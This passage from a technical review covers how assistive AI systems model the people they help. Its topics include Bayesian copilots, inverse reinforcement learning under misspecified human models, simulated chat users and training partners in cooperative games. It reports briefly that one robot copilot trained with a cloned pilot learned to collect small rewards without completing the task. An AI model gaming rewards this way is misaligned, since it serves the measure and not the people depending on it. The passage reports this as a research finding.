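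Other systems adjust for skill separately from the goal. The 2025 review by Farhadi and colleagues describes giving the machine more control when a user takes too long or issues erratic commands. But the stray push toward cup B makes it less likely both that the user wants cup A and that the user is an expert, so a copilot with this rule would take more control just as its estimate of the goal became less certain. A copilot that infers both goal and skill could instead choose motions that suit either cup.

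### Mistakes in planning

A pilot can also steer steadily into a dead end because she did not think far enough ahead. Her pushes would be consistent, so the calculation above would count her as an expert.

Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan only a little at a time. The simulated person searches until it has examined a limited number of states, carries out the partial plan, then searches again. The limit for each search is random and averages 38 states at the usual settings. The search favours states with a low estimated total cost. It explores a state *s* with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost of reaching *s* plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and γ sets how random the search is. The observer uses a particle filter in which each particle pairs a goal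 with a plan the person may be following.

In one test, a character in a maze needs keys to reach one of three gems. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needs to collect two other keys, and gets stuck. The algorithm still infers that it wanted the blue gem, because a short search could have produced the failed plan.

Eight people judged the character's goal in ten recordings, six of which showed detours or failures. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the algorithm's and 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. In a recording where the character turned back for another key, the Boltzmann model kept favouring the wrong gem. It treats the noise in each step as independent, so a deliberate return looks much like a series of random steps that undo earlier ones.

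The planning model's advantage in accuracy came mostly at the start. A quarter of the way through the maze recordings, it ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for a Boltzmann model that had seen the recordings in advance. By the three-quarter mark, the Boltzmann model was ahead, at 80% to 74%. The Boltzmann model was also ahead throughout a task of inferring a computer intruder's aims. Some of these recordings came from simulated planners that matched the planning model's assumptions, which favoured that model.

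On recordings from five people, the planning model's accuracy at the three-quarter mark was 79% in the maze and 73% in a block-stacking task. It was 53% in the maze with simulated planners that examined only 8 states on average. The algorithm uses the same distribution of search limits for everyone, so it does not learn that a particular person plans less far ahead than others.

### A pilot who steers in reverse

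Some pilots are impossible to tell apart by watching them. A pilot who wants B but steers in reverse, pushing toward A with probability 0.9, behaves exactly like an expert who wants A, so watching never changes the odds between the two explanations. If the copilot initially assumes that experts are 99 times as common as reversed pilots, steady pushing toward A can raise its belief that the pilot wants A to at most 0.99.

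Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that every reward is compatible with a person's behaviour, even if the observer knows the person's whole policy π. Watching for longer therefore cannot help. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner *p*, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy and so includes the person's skill and habits. For every R there is a planner with p(R) = π, because *p* can ignore the reward and always produce π.

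A common remedy in statistics is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy π, and some absurd ones contain little else. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts out π. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants only to do what π does.

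Preferring simplicity does not rule out the reversed pilot either. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying *p*. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so a person with the opposite reward and the opposite planner behaves identically, and describing her takes only two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of many biases, but they leave this as a conjecture.

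Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think, from the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Opposite goals can therefore lead to the same call when they are paired with different beliefs about who has the better hand.

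Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, if nothing favours one reward over another, some possible reward makes the assistant's loss at least half the largest possible loss, whatever the assistant does. For example, suppose a person wants one of two cups, and the assistant fetches A with probability *q* and B otherwise. It fails with probability 1 − *q* if she wants A and *q* if she wants B, and one of these is always at least one half.

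A copilot's designer does not have to consider every possible planner, so this problem is less discouraging than it sounds. The assumption that people push toward what they want more often than away from it rules out the reversed pilot. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

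### Where the assumptions can come from

One source is what people have in common. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets a person's reliability vary from place to place, so that a pilot can be steady in open space and shaky near the glass. The probability of a path ξ is proportional to

exp(−Σ β(s) c(s)),

where the sum runs over the states on the path, c(s) is the cost of being in state *s*, and β(s) is the person's reliability there.

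With one person, only the product β(s)c(s) affects behaviour. A pilot who brushes past the glass may think it matters a lot (a cost of 2) but be clumsy there (a reliability of 0.5), or she may think it matters half as much and be twice as reliable. The product is 1 in both cases. Lerner therefore proposes using several people who share a goal, with one cost function for all of them and a separate β(s) for each, so that differences between people count as differences in skill.

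This still doesn't rule out the reversed pilot, because changing the sign of both the shared cost and everyone's β(s) leaves every product the same. The designer must therefore also require β(s) to be positive. A mistake that everybody makes would look like a shared preference. Lerner reports that the method recovered the settings of simulated walkers in a small grid, but did not run the planned tests on recordings of people playing Overcooked.

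*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also uses differences between people. It assumes an upper limit, which the designer must supply, on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance, and finds the rewards under which that person's behaviour stays within the limit. This excludes any reward under which the person is doing almost everything wrong, which deals with the reversed pilot. The method can recover the right set of rewards even if nobody is close to optimal, provided that the people in the data together cover enough of the task.

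*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a result that people who plan over different lengths of time can jointly reveal both their reward and how heavily they discount the future. It also explains how a known goal helps. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1,

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

so choices reveal only differences in Q, which mixes what a person wants with what the person expects to happen. A tennis player who is serving wants to win the game. Once the reward is fixed in this way, the player's choices give evidence about their expectations.

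In shared autonomy, the copilot can easily set a known goal by asking a new pilot to pick up a particular cup before they start. If nine of her first ten pushes go toward it, the odds are 9.6 to 1 that she is an expert and not a novice, and about 43 million to 1 against her being a reversed pilot. If she later pushes A, A, B toward a goal of her own, the belief that her goal is A is 0.83, instead of 0.68 without the test, assuming she steers as carefully for herself as she did in the test.

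More complicated behaviour is harder to learn this way. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps but ran into serious practical difficulties, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

The copilot can also ask the pilot what she wants. After A, A, B, its best option without asking is the middle path, at a cost of 5. If going directly to either cup costs 4, knowing the right one lowers the cost by 1. A copilot that assumes the pilot is an expert expects heading for A to cost only 4.6, so it expects her answer to lower the cost by only 0.6. Overrating the pilot's skill therefore makes a copilot too reluctant to ask. Interpreting her answer also requires assuming that she tells the truth, which is usually safe.

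### What a wrong human model costs

A copilot that misjudges how steady a pilot is can still learn what she prefers if it watches her for long enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for the Boltzmann model with unlimited data. In that model, doubling β, which represents the pilot's steadiness, has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. An observer with the wrong β therefore infers rewards that are all off by the same factor, but still ranks every policy correctly.

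If the aim is only to identify the best policies, the Boltzmann model works under even weaker conditions. It is enough that the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. A model that assumes people act optimally fails if they make any error. In the two-cup example, experts and novices both push toward their cup more than half the time, so any assumed reliability above one half eventually leads to the right cup. But this may take more than three pushes, so a copilot that has to act after three can't rely on it.

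An observer's errors about what a person can see or foresee do not fade with more data. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward, and heads for it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be worth much less than the top one. In simulations with several such biases, assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference far more than correctly modelled biases did.

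A robot can be misled just as badly when it is wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge a cheaper one, and a robot that doesn't know this infers that they like flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst one for their true reward among the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates strongly toward the opposite reward.

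Researchers disagree about how often small modelling errors lead to large mistakes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a pessimistic result and an optimistic one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic result is that, in tasks with continuous actions, for any recordings and any human model, a person could behave arbitrarily close to the model and still have a true reward very far from the one the observer infers. The proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny ranges around the exact recorded actions, and a real person is unlikely to deviate from the model in this way.

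The optimistic result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability must curve downward as the reward parameter θ varies, at a rate of at least *c*. Then the average squared error in θ is at most

(2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ],

where π* is the person's true policy, π̃ is the assumed one, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the human model halves this limit. The condition fails if two distant goals explain an action well and the goals between them explain it badly.

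Hong and colleagues also bounded the modelling error for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and an observer who assumes a discount of 0.99 when the person's is 0.98, the bound on the divergence is 500. If the model instead gave all five actions equal probability, the divergence would never exceed log 5, or about 1.6.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence. In one, ten people played a version of Lunar Lander in which the observer had to infer the landing pad's location. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who expected skilled flying could mistake their poor control for a different goal. The researchers trained a clone to imitate the recorded play and used it to represent the true human policy. They then tested models of the player that ranged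 from near-optimal flying to the clone itself. The closer the model was to the clone, the smaller the error in the inferred location.

This supports using better human models, but the test was fairly easy. Each step toward the clone reduced every kind of error at once, whereas a real designer might fix one bias and leave another. Pooling ten people into one clone also removed the differences in skill between them.

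Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that compares rankings, and prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

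Any function of the state, Φ, can be used to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which the person cannot affect, so Φ cannot be inferred from their behaviour. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 but the person's is 0.98, the terms no longer cancel. Each step leaves a remainder of 0.01 · Φ(s′), which can outweigh the person's real reward because Φ has no size limit.

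Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of these results. A copilot that chooses between two cups or looks for one landing pad has no such Φ to infer. In Lunar Lander, the numerical error is also meaningful because it measures how far the inferred pad is from the real one. The pessimistic results apply more to machines that must infer an open-ended reward.

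They also proved that, even for simple goals, no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee that the error in the ranking stays small when the person's behaviour differs slightly from what the model predicts. Someone who barely prefers A to B acts almost exactly like someone who barely prefers B to A, and confusing the two would do little harm to either. But a pilot who strongly prefers one and can hardly control the joystick behaves in the same way, and for her the mistake is serious.

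### When no listed goal fits

Erratic pushes may also mean that the pilot wants something the copilot has not considered. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the Boltzmann model to detect this. The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β) over the person's objective and β. If one objective explains the person's input well, the belief moves toward that objective and a high β. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every objective, the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input.

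In one set of examples, a person guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's possible objectives were efficiency, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from the laptop. It inferred the right objective with a high β from a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, and with a moderately high β from a real person's less steady demonstration. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not among the robot's objectives, its belief spread over all the objectives at the lowest values of β.

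Bobu and colleagues also estimate β from a single shove while the robot is moving. They compare the effort of the shove, ‖u‖², with that of the gentlest shove *u** that would have had the same effect on the things the robot knows about:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where *k* is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the weight on effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so it gives a high β̂. A twist to keep the cup upright moves it only slightly closer to the table for the same effort, so β̂ is low.

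In one example, a robot with a fixed β misread attempts to keep the cup upright as instructions about its distance from the table, and the robot's path began to oscillate. The robot that estimated β largely ignored these attempts, so it avoided learning the wrong thing but still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

A low β can mean that the pilot is unsteady or that her goal is unlisted, since in both cases her actions fit every listed goal poorly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing goal for noise, especially when its list of objectives is long, and that it may need much more input to tell the difference. Suppose an unlisted spoon lies midway between the cups. A pilot who wants it pushes left and right equally often as she corrects her course, while a novice who wants A pushes toward A 60% of the time. Even if these were the only two possibilities, the novice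 would need to make about 114 pushes, on average, before the evidence favoured A by ten to one. If the joystick also records forward pushes, the copilot may notice sooner that the pilot who wants the spoon is heading between the cups.

A system gains little from detecting a missing goal if it cannot add that goal. In the unfamiliar third scene of the study by Fu and colleagues, Casper could not add new goals to its skill library but kept trying to infer what people wanted, which made the task take longer.

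## Whether simulated partners should be varied or true to life

Leaving a kind of person out of training causes much the same trouble as leaving out a goal. A copilot trained only with steady pilots treats a shaky pilot's pushes on the controls as a steady pilot's deliberate choices. Researchers disagree about how to prevent this. Strouse and colleagues made their training partners as varied as they could and didn't require any of them to behave like a person. Carroll and colleagues built a training partner that imitated people. When either kind of assistant works well with people it hasn't trained with, it is hard to tell whether variety or realism was responsible, because accurate copies of many people are also varied.

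In theory, training with varied partners keeps a copilot from ruling out a kind of pilot it may meet, while training with a realistic mix gives it accurate starting odds. Suppose nine in ten real pilots are steady and the rest are shaky, and each push is three times as likely from the kind of pilot who made it as from the other kind. A copilot that trained with equal numbers of each starts at even odds instead of the correct 9 to 1 in favour of a steady pilot, and it needs two pushes from a steady pilot to make up the difference. A copilot that trained only with steady pilots gives a shaky one a probability of zero, which no number of pushes can raise.

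The proportions matter more when the copilot has to choose how to help before it can learn about the pilot. Suppose bold help scores 10 with a steady pilot and 0 with a shaky one, while cautious help scores 7 with both. If nine in ten real pilots are steady, bold help averages 9, so the copilot should be bold. But if it trains with equal numbers of steady and shaky pilots, bold help averages only 5, so it learns to be cautious and loses an average of 2 points per real pilot.

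By this reasoning, an assistant that adapts to its partner mainly needs varied simulated partners, while one that can't adapt needs the different kinds of partner in realistic proportions. But this assumes that some of the varied partners resemble real ones, which a designer can check only by experiment.

### Replaying five minutes of steering

Sha and colleagues built a simulated pilot that replays stretches of recorded steering and needs less than five minutes of data per task. In the recordings, a person steered a robot arm by moving a second, hand-held arm. The three tasks were fitting a gear onto a shaft so it meshed with its neighbours, threading a nut onto a bolt, and pushing a peg into a hole, all with less than a millimetre of clearance.

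To find a stretch to replay, the pilot compares gripper positions *p*, orientations *q* and openings *u* using the distance

d = α₁‖p − p′‖ + α₂ · angle(q, q′) + α₃|u − u′|,

with weights α that make the nearest recorded command the best available prediction. It finds the *k* nearest commands and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−d/τ), where a smaller τ favours the closest more strongly. This is the Boltzmann formula with closeness in place of reward. The pilot then replays a run of 5 to 15 commands from that point in the recording, which lasts between a third of a second and a second on the real robot, and looks again. A random disturbance fades in and out as it goes.

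For comparison, Sha and colleagues cloned a pilot from a similarly small set of recordings, following Schaff and Walter. They expanded the set to 2,000 episodes by shifting and rotating the recordings, then trained a diffusion model to imitate the expanded set. They trained one copilot with the cloned pilot and another with the nearest-neighbour pilot, and tested both copilots with five pilots, for 1,000 simulated trials per pairing. The table shows average progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the copilot trained with the nearest-neighbour pilot.

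| Pilot in the test | Nut, alone | Nut, with copilot | Peg, alone | Peg, with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Noisy | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Expert | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Cloned | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

On nut threading, the copilot helped every pilot, but it brought the cloned pilot only to 0.21. This weak result matters most because the cloned pilot is the only unfamiliar pilot in the table that does not derive from the copilot. Sha and colleagues made the expert pilot by imitating 2,000 successful episodes in which this copilot helped, and they made the laggy and noisy pilots by degrading the expert. All three therefore already move in ways that suit the copilot. A diffusion copilot that learned from the same expert episodes did better with the cloned pilot, reaching 0.34 on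 nuts and 0.89 on pegs.

The expert pilot's progress on the peg task fell from 0.99 to 0.93, a drop that may matter more than its size suggests. Progress measures how far the gripper is from its final position, on a scale of 15 centimetres. A score of 0.93 could therefore mean that the peg stopped a centimetre short, or that one trial in fourteen made no progress and the rest succeeded. With 1,000 trials, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The copilot had learned to correct a clumsy pilot, and it apparently kept correcting the expert, who needed no help.

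The copilot that trained with the clone was far worse. It never scored above 0.02 on the nut with any pilot, and it lowered every pilot's progress on the peg to between 0.40 and 0.46. Sha and colleagues think that the copilot's exploration pushed the clone into situations where it behaved badly, so the pair rarely succeeded and the copilot learned to collect the small rewards available without success.

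This is good evidence for replaying over cloning when data are this scarce, but it doesn't show whether variety or realism matters more. The nearest-neighbour pilot stays close to commands a person gave, but it also randomly varies which recording it follows, for how long, and with what disturbance. The noisy pilot in the test uses the same kind of fading disturbance that the copilot trained with. The comparison includes no copilot trained on replayed commands without disturbance.

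People also tried the system on a real robot. Novices fitting gears did better with the copilot trained with the nearest-neighbour pilot than with the one trained with the clone, and said it followed their intent better. That copilot also raised success on nut threading by up to 30% compared with steering without help. Sha and colleagues describe the copilot as largely insensitive to the user's skill, but their study with people can't show this because the twelve novices worked only on gears and pegs, and the four experienced users only on nuts, with five attempts per method. All sixteen were male students aged between 20 and 30.

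### Chat users invented by a model or learned from people

Designers of chat assistants face the same choice, and they usually have a language model play the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this produces assistants that work better with people. They changed only the simulated user and kept the assistant, reward and training method the same.

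The assistant was a small language model with 3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges each. Every simulated user had a hidden goal, such as rewriting a text more concisely. Two other language models, given the goal, scored each conversation as a whole. The assistant received only the messages, so this was an assistance game in which the simulated user served as the human policy.

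Suh and colleagues built four simulated users from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The first played a user from the opening message onward, following written instructions to be vague, make mistakes and so on.
- The second did the same but started from an opening message that a real person had written.
- The third also started from a real opening, and received one of four descriptions at random. Three described a particular kind of user, such as an impatient one or a careless typist, and the fourth was the standard one.
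- The last did not play a role. The researchers trained it further to predict what people wrote in 268,636 real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and it too started from real openings.

They compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply and other language models check it against a list of requirements. They also paired each assistant with several simulated users, including one that was trained on a later set of conversations and was not used to train any assistant. The table gives the share of WildBench comparisons each assistant won against the untrained one, counting ties as half, and its average score out of 100 in simulated conversations.

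| Simulated user in training | WildBench wins against the untrained assistant | Score with the first role-played user | Score with the user learned from later chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Role-played, invented opening | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-played, real opening | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-played, real opening, varied personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Learned from chats | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

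Suh and colleagues' four trained assistants performed almost equally well with the first role-played user, but were ten points apart with a simulated user learned from people. Earlier researchers often tested an assistant with the same role-played user that had trained it, so they could not have seen this difference.

Then 283 people tried the assistants. Each person chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, and worked on it for at least five turns. At each turn, they compared replies from two assistants and continued from the one they preferred. The assistant trained with the first role-played user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so it was not measurably better. The assistant trained with the learned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-played user. The 95% confidence intervals extend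 about four points either way, so these last two advantages are modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

Writing is a favourable test for the learned user. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it had its largest lead over the role-play-trained assistant in creative writing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the person. The people in the study also compared the learned user's assistant only with one trained with the crudest role-played user, whose openings were invented. Their preference may therefore be partly due to the real openings, as well as to what the learned user wrote later. Nobody in the study used an assistant trained with personas, so the evidence that personas help but fall short of human data comes entirely from automated tests.

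Using a more capable model for the persona-playing user made little difference. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind that user with a newer one of 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistant won 52.3% of comparisons with the earlier one, which could be chance. When they enlarged the learned user from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the new assistant won 56.8%, which is unlikely to be chance.

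### Why role-played users are too alike

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that the first stage of a language model's training produces a good model of people and the second stage spoils it. In the first stage, the language model learns to predict text written by a great many people. In the second, developers train it to follow instructions and to answer in one consistent voice.

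Let *u* be the next message, *c* the conversation so far, and *z* everything about the speaker that affects what they say, including their beliefs and mood. The distribution of human messages is

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

This has the same form as the single policy with memory that can stand in for a population of pilots, but with a continuous range of speakers instead of a few types. The model learns to predict the next word without receiving *z*, so an ideal predictor has to average over the people who might be speaking. Each message narrows that range, just as each left pass made the left-passing type of pilot more likely. Training for a consistent voice makes p(z | c) nearly the same whatever the conversation contains, so most of the variety disappears.

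Kang and colleagues checked this with pairs of models from before and after the second stage. If a model matches people, human messages should be about as predictable to it as its own. This was true of the pretrained models, but for the instruction-trained models, their own messages were very predictable and human messages much less so. The researchers also used a score that reaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. On three sets of conversations, pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and instruction-trained models scored considerably lower.

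In one of their tests, a user with a private list of preferences planned a trip with an assistant. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was, a person and a pretrained model both said they were fine, while an instruction-trained model immediately asked for outdoor seating and places that were careful about COVID. Across the test, instruction-trained models stated 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people. Kang and colleagues note that part of this gap comes from wording, since a preference is easier to count when the model copies it from the list. Still, an assistant that practises with such a user does not need to learn to ask questions, because the user volunteers the goal at once.

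The pretrained models did not always have an advantage. In conversations about bookings, the researchers compared the models' sequences of three conversational moves, such as asking or informing, with people's, using a divergence that is zero when the two match. The larger pretrained models scored between 0.325 and 0.331 and their further-trained versions between 0.321 and 0.389, so in one pair the pretrained model did no better. A "tandem" arrangement, in which the pretrained model writes several candidate messages and an instruction-trained model picks one but cannot rewrite it, did best, at 0.280.

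Kang and colleagues did not train any assistants, so they have not shown that a pretrained model would be a better practice partner. They also report that both kinds of model have a weakness when simulating novices, which is that they have too much knowledge and do not easily suppress it. Pretrained models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. A simulated population can therefore produce messages that match human messages overall and still include too few badly confused people.

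### New partners in new kitchens

Zhang and colleagues argued that training should vary the environment as well as the partner, because a household robot will meet unfamiliar people in unfamiliar homes. In their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, six programs first learn to cook with copies of themselves in randomly generated kitchens. A new program then trains in random kitchens with 18 partners, which are three saved versions of each of the first six, as in fictitious co-play.

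In a simpler game, two players move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if both stop at the same one. Programs trained with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners. A program trained with copies of itself and moving goals coped with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, it earned about half as much as the program trained with varied partners and moving goals.

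Zhang and colleagues kept the five standard Overcooked kitchens out of their program's training, while the methods that vary only partners trained separately in each of those kitchens. Their program still had the highest average score with unfamiliar programs and with clones of human players. It also served people best in a study where 73 participants played in two of the five kitchens, although most of the rival programs had trained in those kitchens and it had not.

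More varied partners do not explain this. To measure how much a set of partners differs, Zhang and colleagues put them all in the same situation and calculated

H(average of their action probabilities) − average of H(each partner's action probabilities),

where H is entropy. The result is zero if every partner would act the same way, and it grows as they disagree. Averaged over the five kitchens, their own partners scored 0.299. The partners from fictitious co-play scored 0.309, those from MEP 0.336 and those from CoMeDi 0.429, so the program that worked best with people had trained with the least varied partners by this measure. A likely reason is that a fixed routine for one kitchen is useless in the next, so the program had to respond to what its partner was doing. Learning to predict the next state of the game may also have contributed, and the comparison with people doesn't separate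 the two.

The network's only memory of the game so far is a list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next, and this list holds the program's information about its partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues recorded these numbers over many games with partners from the early, middle and late stages of training. For each moment in the game, they fitted a linear classifier, which uses weighted sums of the numbers to tell the three stages apart. They tested each classifier on games they had not used to fit it.

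The classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. The same procedure did not work on the program that had trained only with copies of itself and so had never had to tell weak partners from strong ones. When the researchers applied the classifier to games with people, the participants it labelled as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was weak.

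A network can encode information that doesn't affect its actions, so Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the program behaved differently with different partners. They found situations that the program had reached with partners from all three stages, and measured how much its choice of action depended on the stage. The dependence was greater than chance in every standard kitchen. In one situation, the program holds an onion, one pot needs one more onion to start cooking, and a nearer pot needs two more. With a well-trained partner, the program usually adds its onion to the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to bring the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the farther pot, which ensures that one soup starts cooking.

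A copilot needs this kind of adaptation, and the program learned it without any human data. But no method in the comparison trained with recordings of people, so the study can't show whether training with realistic partners would have worked even better.

### Programs written without practice partners

An assistant may not need varied or realistic partners if it already has knowledge of how people tend to cooperate. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of a cooperative game, a place to write and run code, and two hours to write a program that would play well with partners others had written independently. The models could test a program only by having it play with itself.

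One of the games was Overcooked V2, a version of the cooking game in which players see only part of the kitchen and sometimes must agree on a signal as they play. In its six standard kitchens, programs written by the model Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 130 and 218 points when paired with programs from its other runs. In the same test, fictitious co-play averaged between 1 and 46 points, and Liang and colleagues' GAMMA averaged between 4 and 17. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

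That comparison is unfair to partner populations. When paired with copies of themselves, the assistants trained with fictitious co-play scored only 22 to 95 points and those trained with GAMMA only 4 to 24, while those trained with ordinary self-play scored at least 145 in every kitchen. The fictitious co-play and GAMMA assistants had mostly failed to learn the cooking, so their scores with unfamiliar partners are poor evidence about the value of training with varied ones.

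The results for Hanabi, in which a perfect score is 25, come closer to testing cooperation with people. Chirra and colleagues paired their programs with two kinds of bot. One kind learned from records of human games, and the other follows written conventions used by a community of human players, such as how to read a hint. Only some of the language models received a description of those conventions.

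| Program | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows written conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method with the human-trained bots | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions not supplied | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by a program of GPT-6 Astra | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The description of how one group of people plays raised Fable's score by more than five points with the bot that follows it. With the bots trained on human games, the score fell by about one point, which is within the margin of error.

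The last program in the table learned by playing billions of moves with itself, and was penalised for departing from the actions a written program would choose. It did best with both kinds of bot. The penalty resembles piKL's, which keeps a planner close to a clone's habits, but here the habits came from a text instead of recordings.

Models trained on so much human writing still depend on human data, from which they may have learned the game, its conventions and what strangers usually expect of each other. Chirra and colleagues tested for memorised solutions and found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, although its programs beat every earlier method in them. The programs also coordinated with one another in two kitchens that the researchers had just designed. The models probably contribute general knowledge of what a partner will find natural. Weaker models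 wrote programs that coordinated much less well.

In the records of the two-hour sessions, Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative practice partners, without being prompted, to check whether its program could cope with them. Chirra and colleagues had no human participants, and they warn against treating their results as evidence that such programs coordinate safely or effectively with people in the real world.

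### Separating variety from realism

The four simulated chat users offer the best chance to separate the effects of variety and realism, because each differs from the one before in a known way. Replacing invented openings with real ones made the openings both more realistic and more varied, and the resulting assistant won 55.2% of comparisons with its predecessor on WildBench. Adding personas made the users more varied without any new human data, and the next assistant won 51.0% of comparisons with its predecessor, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. When the simulated user learned from real conversations instead of playing personas, the win rate over the previous assistant was 58.5%.

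The order is the same in conversations with a simulated user learned from later chats, where real openings added 1.7 points, personas 2.1 and human data 6.0. Variety that a designer invents therefore seems to help a little, and human data more. But three extra personas add little variety, and a designer who wrote three hundred might do much better. The learned user was also more varied than the role-played ones, and Suh and colleagues suggest that this is part of why the assistant trained with it coped with unfamiliar users.

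In another experiment, they removed the simulated user and trained the assistant to write the next reply to a person's message in real conversations. On WildBench, this assistant tied with the one that had practised with the learned user, winning 49.3%, and beat all those that had practised with role-played users. WildBench favours it because the test has the same form as its training. In simulated conversations, it trailed the assistant trained with the learned user by one or two points, perhaps because it was never trained on what followed its replies. Even so, training on real conversations gave most of the benefit of practising with the learned user.

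Realism also has more than one measure, and improving one of them doesn't reliably improve the assistant. Suh and colleagues measured how well learned users of three sizes predicted real messages, using perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. From the smallest to the middle size, perplexity fell from 4.85 to 4.22, but the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one rose only from 67.9% to 68.4%. From the middle to the largest, perplexity fell less, to 4.01, but the win rate rose to 75.0%. Similarly, in Laidlaw and colleagues' cross-evaluation, the builders that trained the best assistants were not the best predictors of individual actions.

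Some of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in their tasks. In Overcooked, an assistant fails with strangers mainly because it has settled on one routine. Training with partners or kitchens that break the routine can fix this, even if the partners don't resemble real people. In peg insertion, the correction for a misaligned peg is the same whoever is steering, so the simulated pilot mainly has to bring the arm to the places where people get stuck, which a few minutes of replayed steering can do. In open conversation, people can say so many things that no designer could list all the ways they differ, so the practical source of variety is a record of what people have said.

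The amount of human data also matters. Two simulated partners both learned by imitating people, but a clone built from five minutes of steering was useless, while a simulated user built from 268,636 conversations was the best that Suh and colleagues tried. When the imitator has little data, an assistant that is still learning soon leads it into situations that the imitator's recordings don't cover.

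## Whether novices and experts need different help

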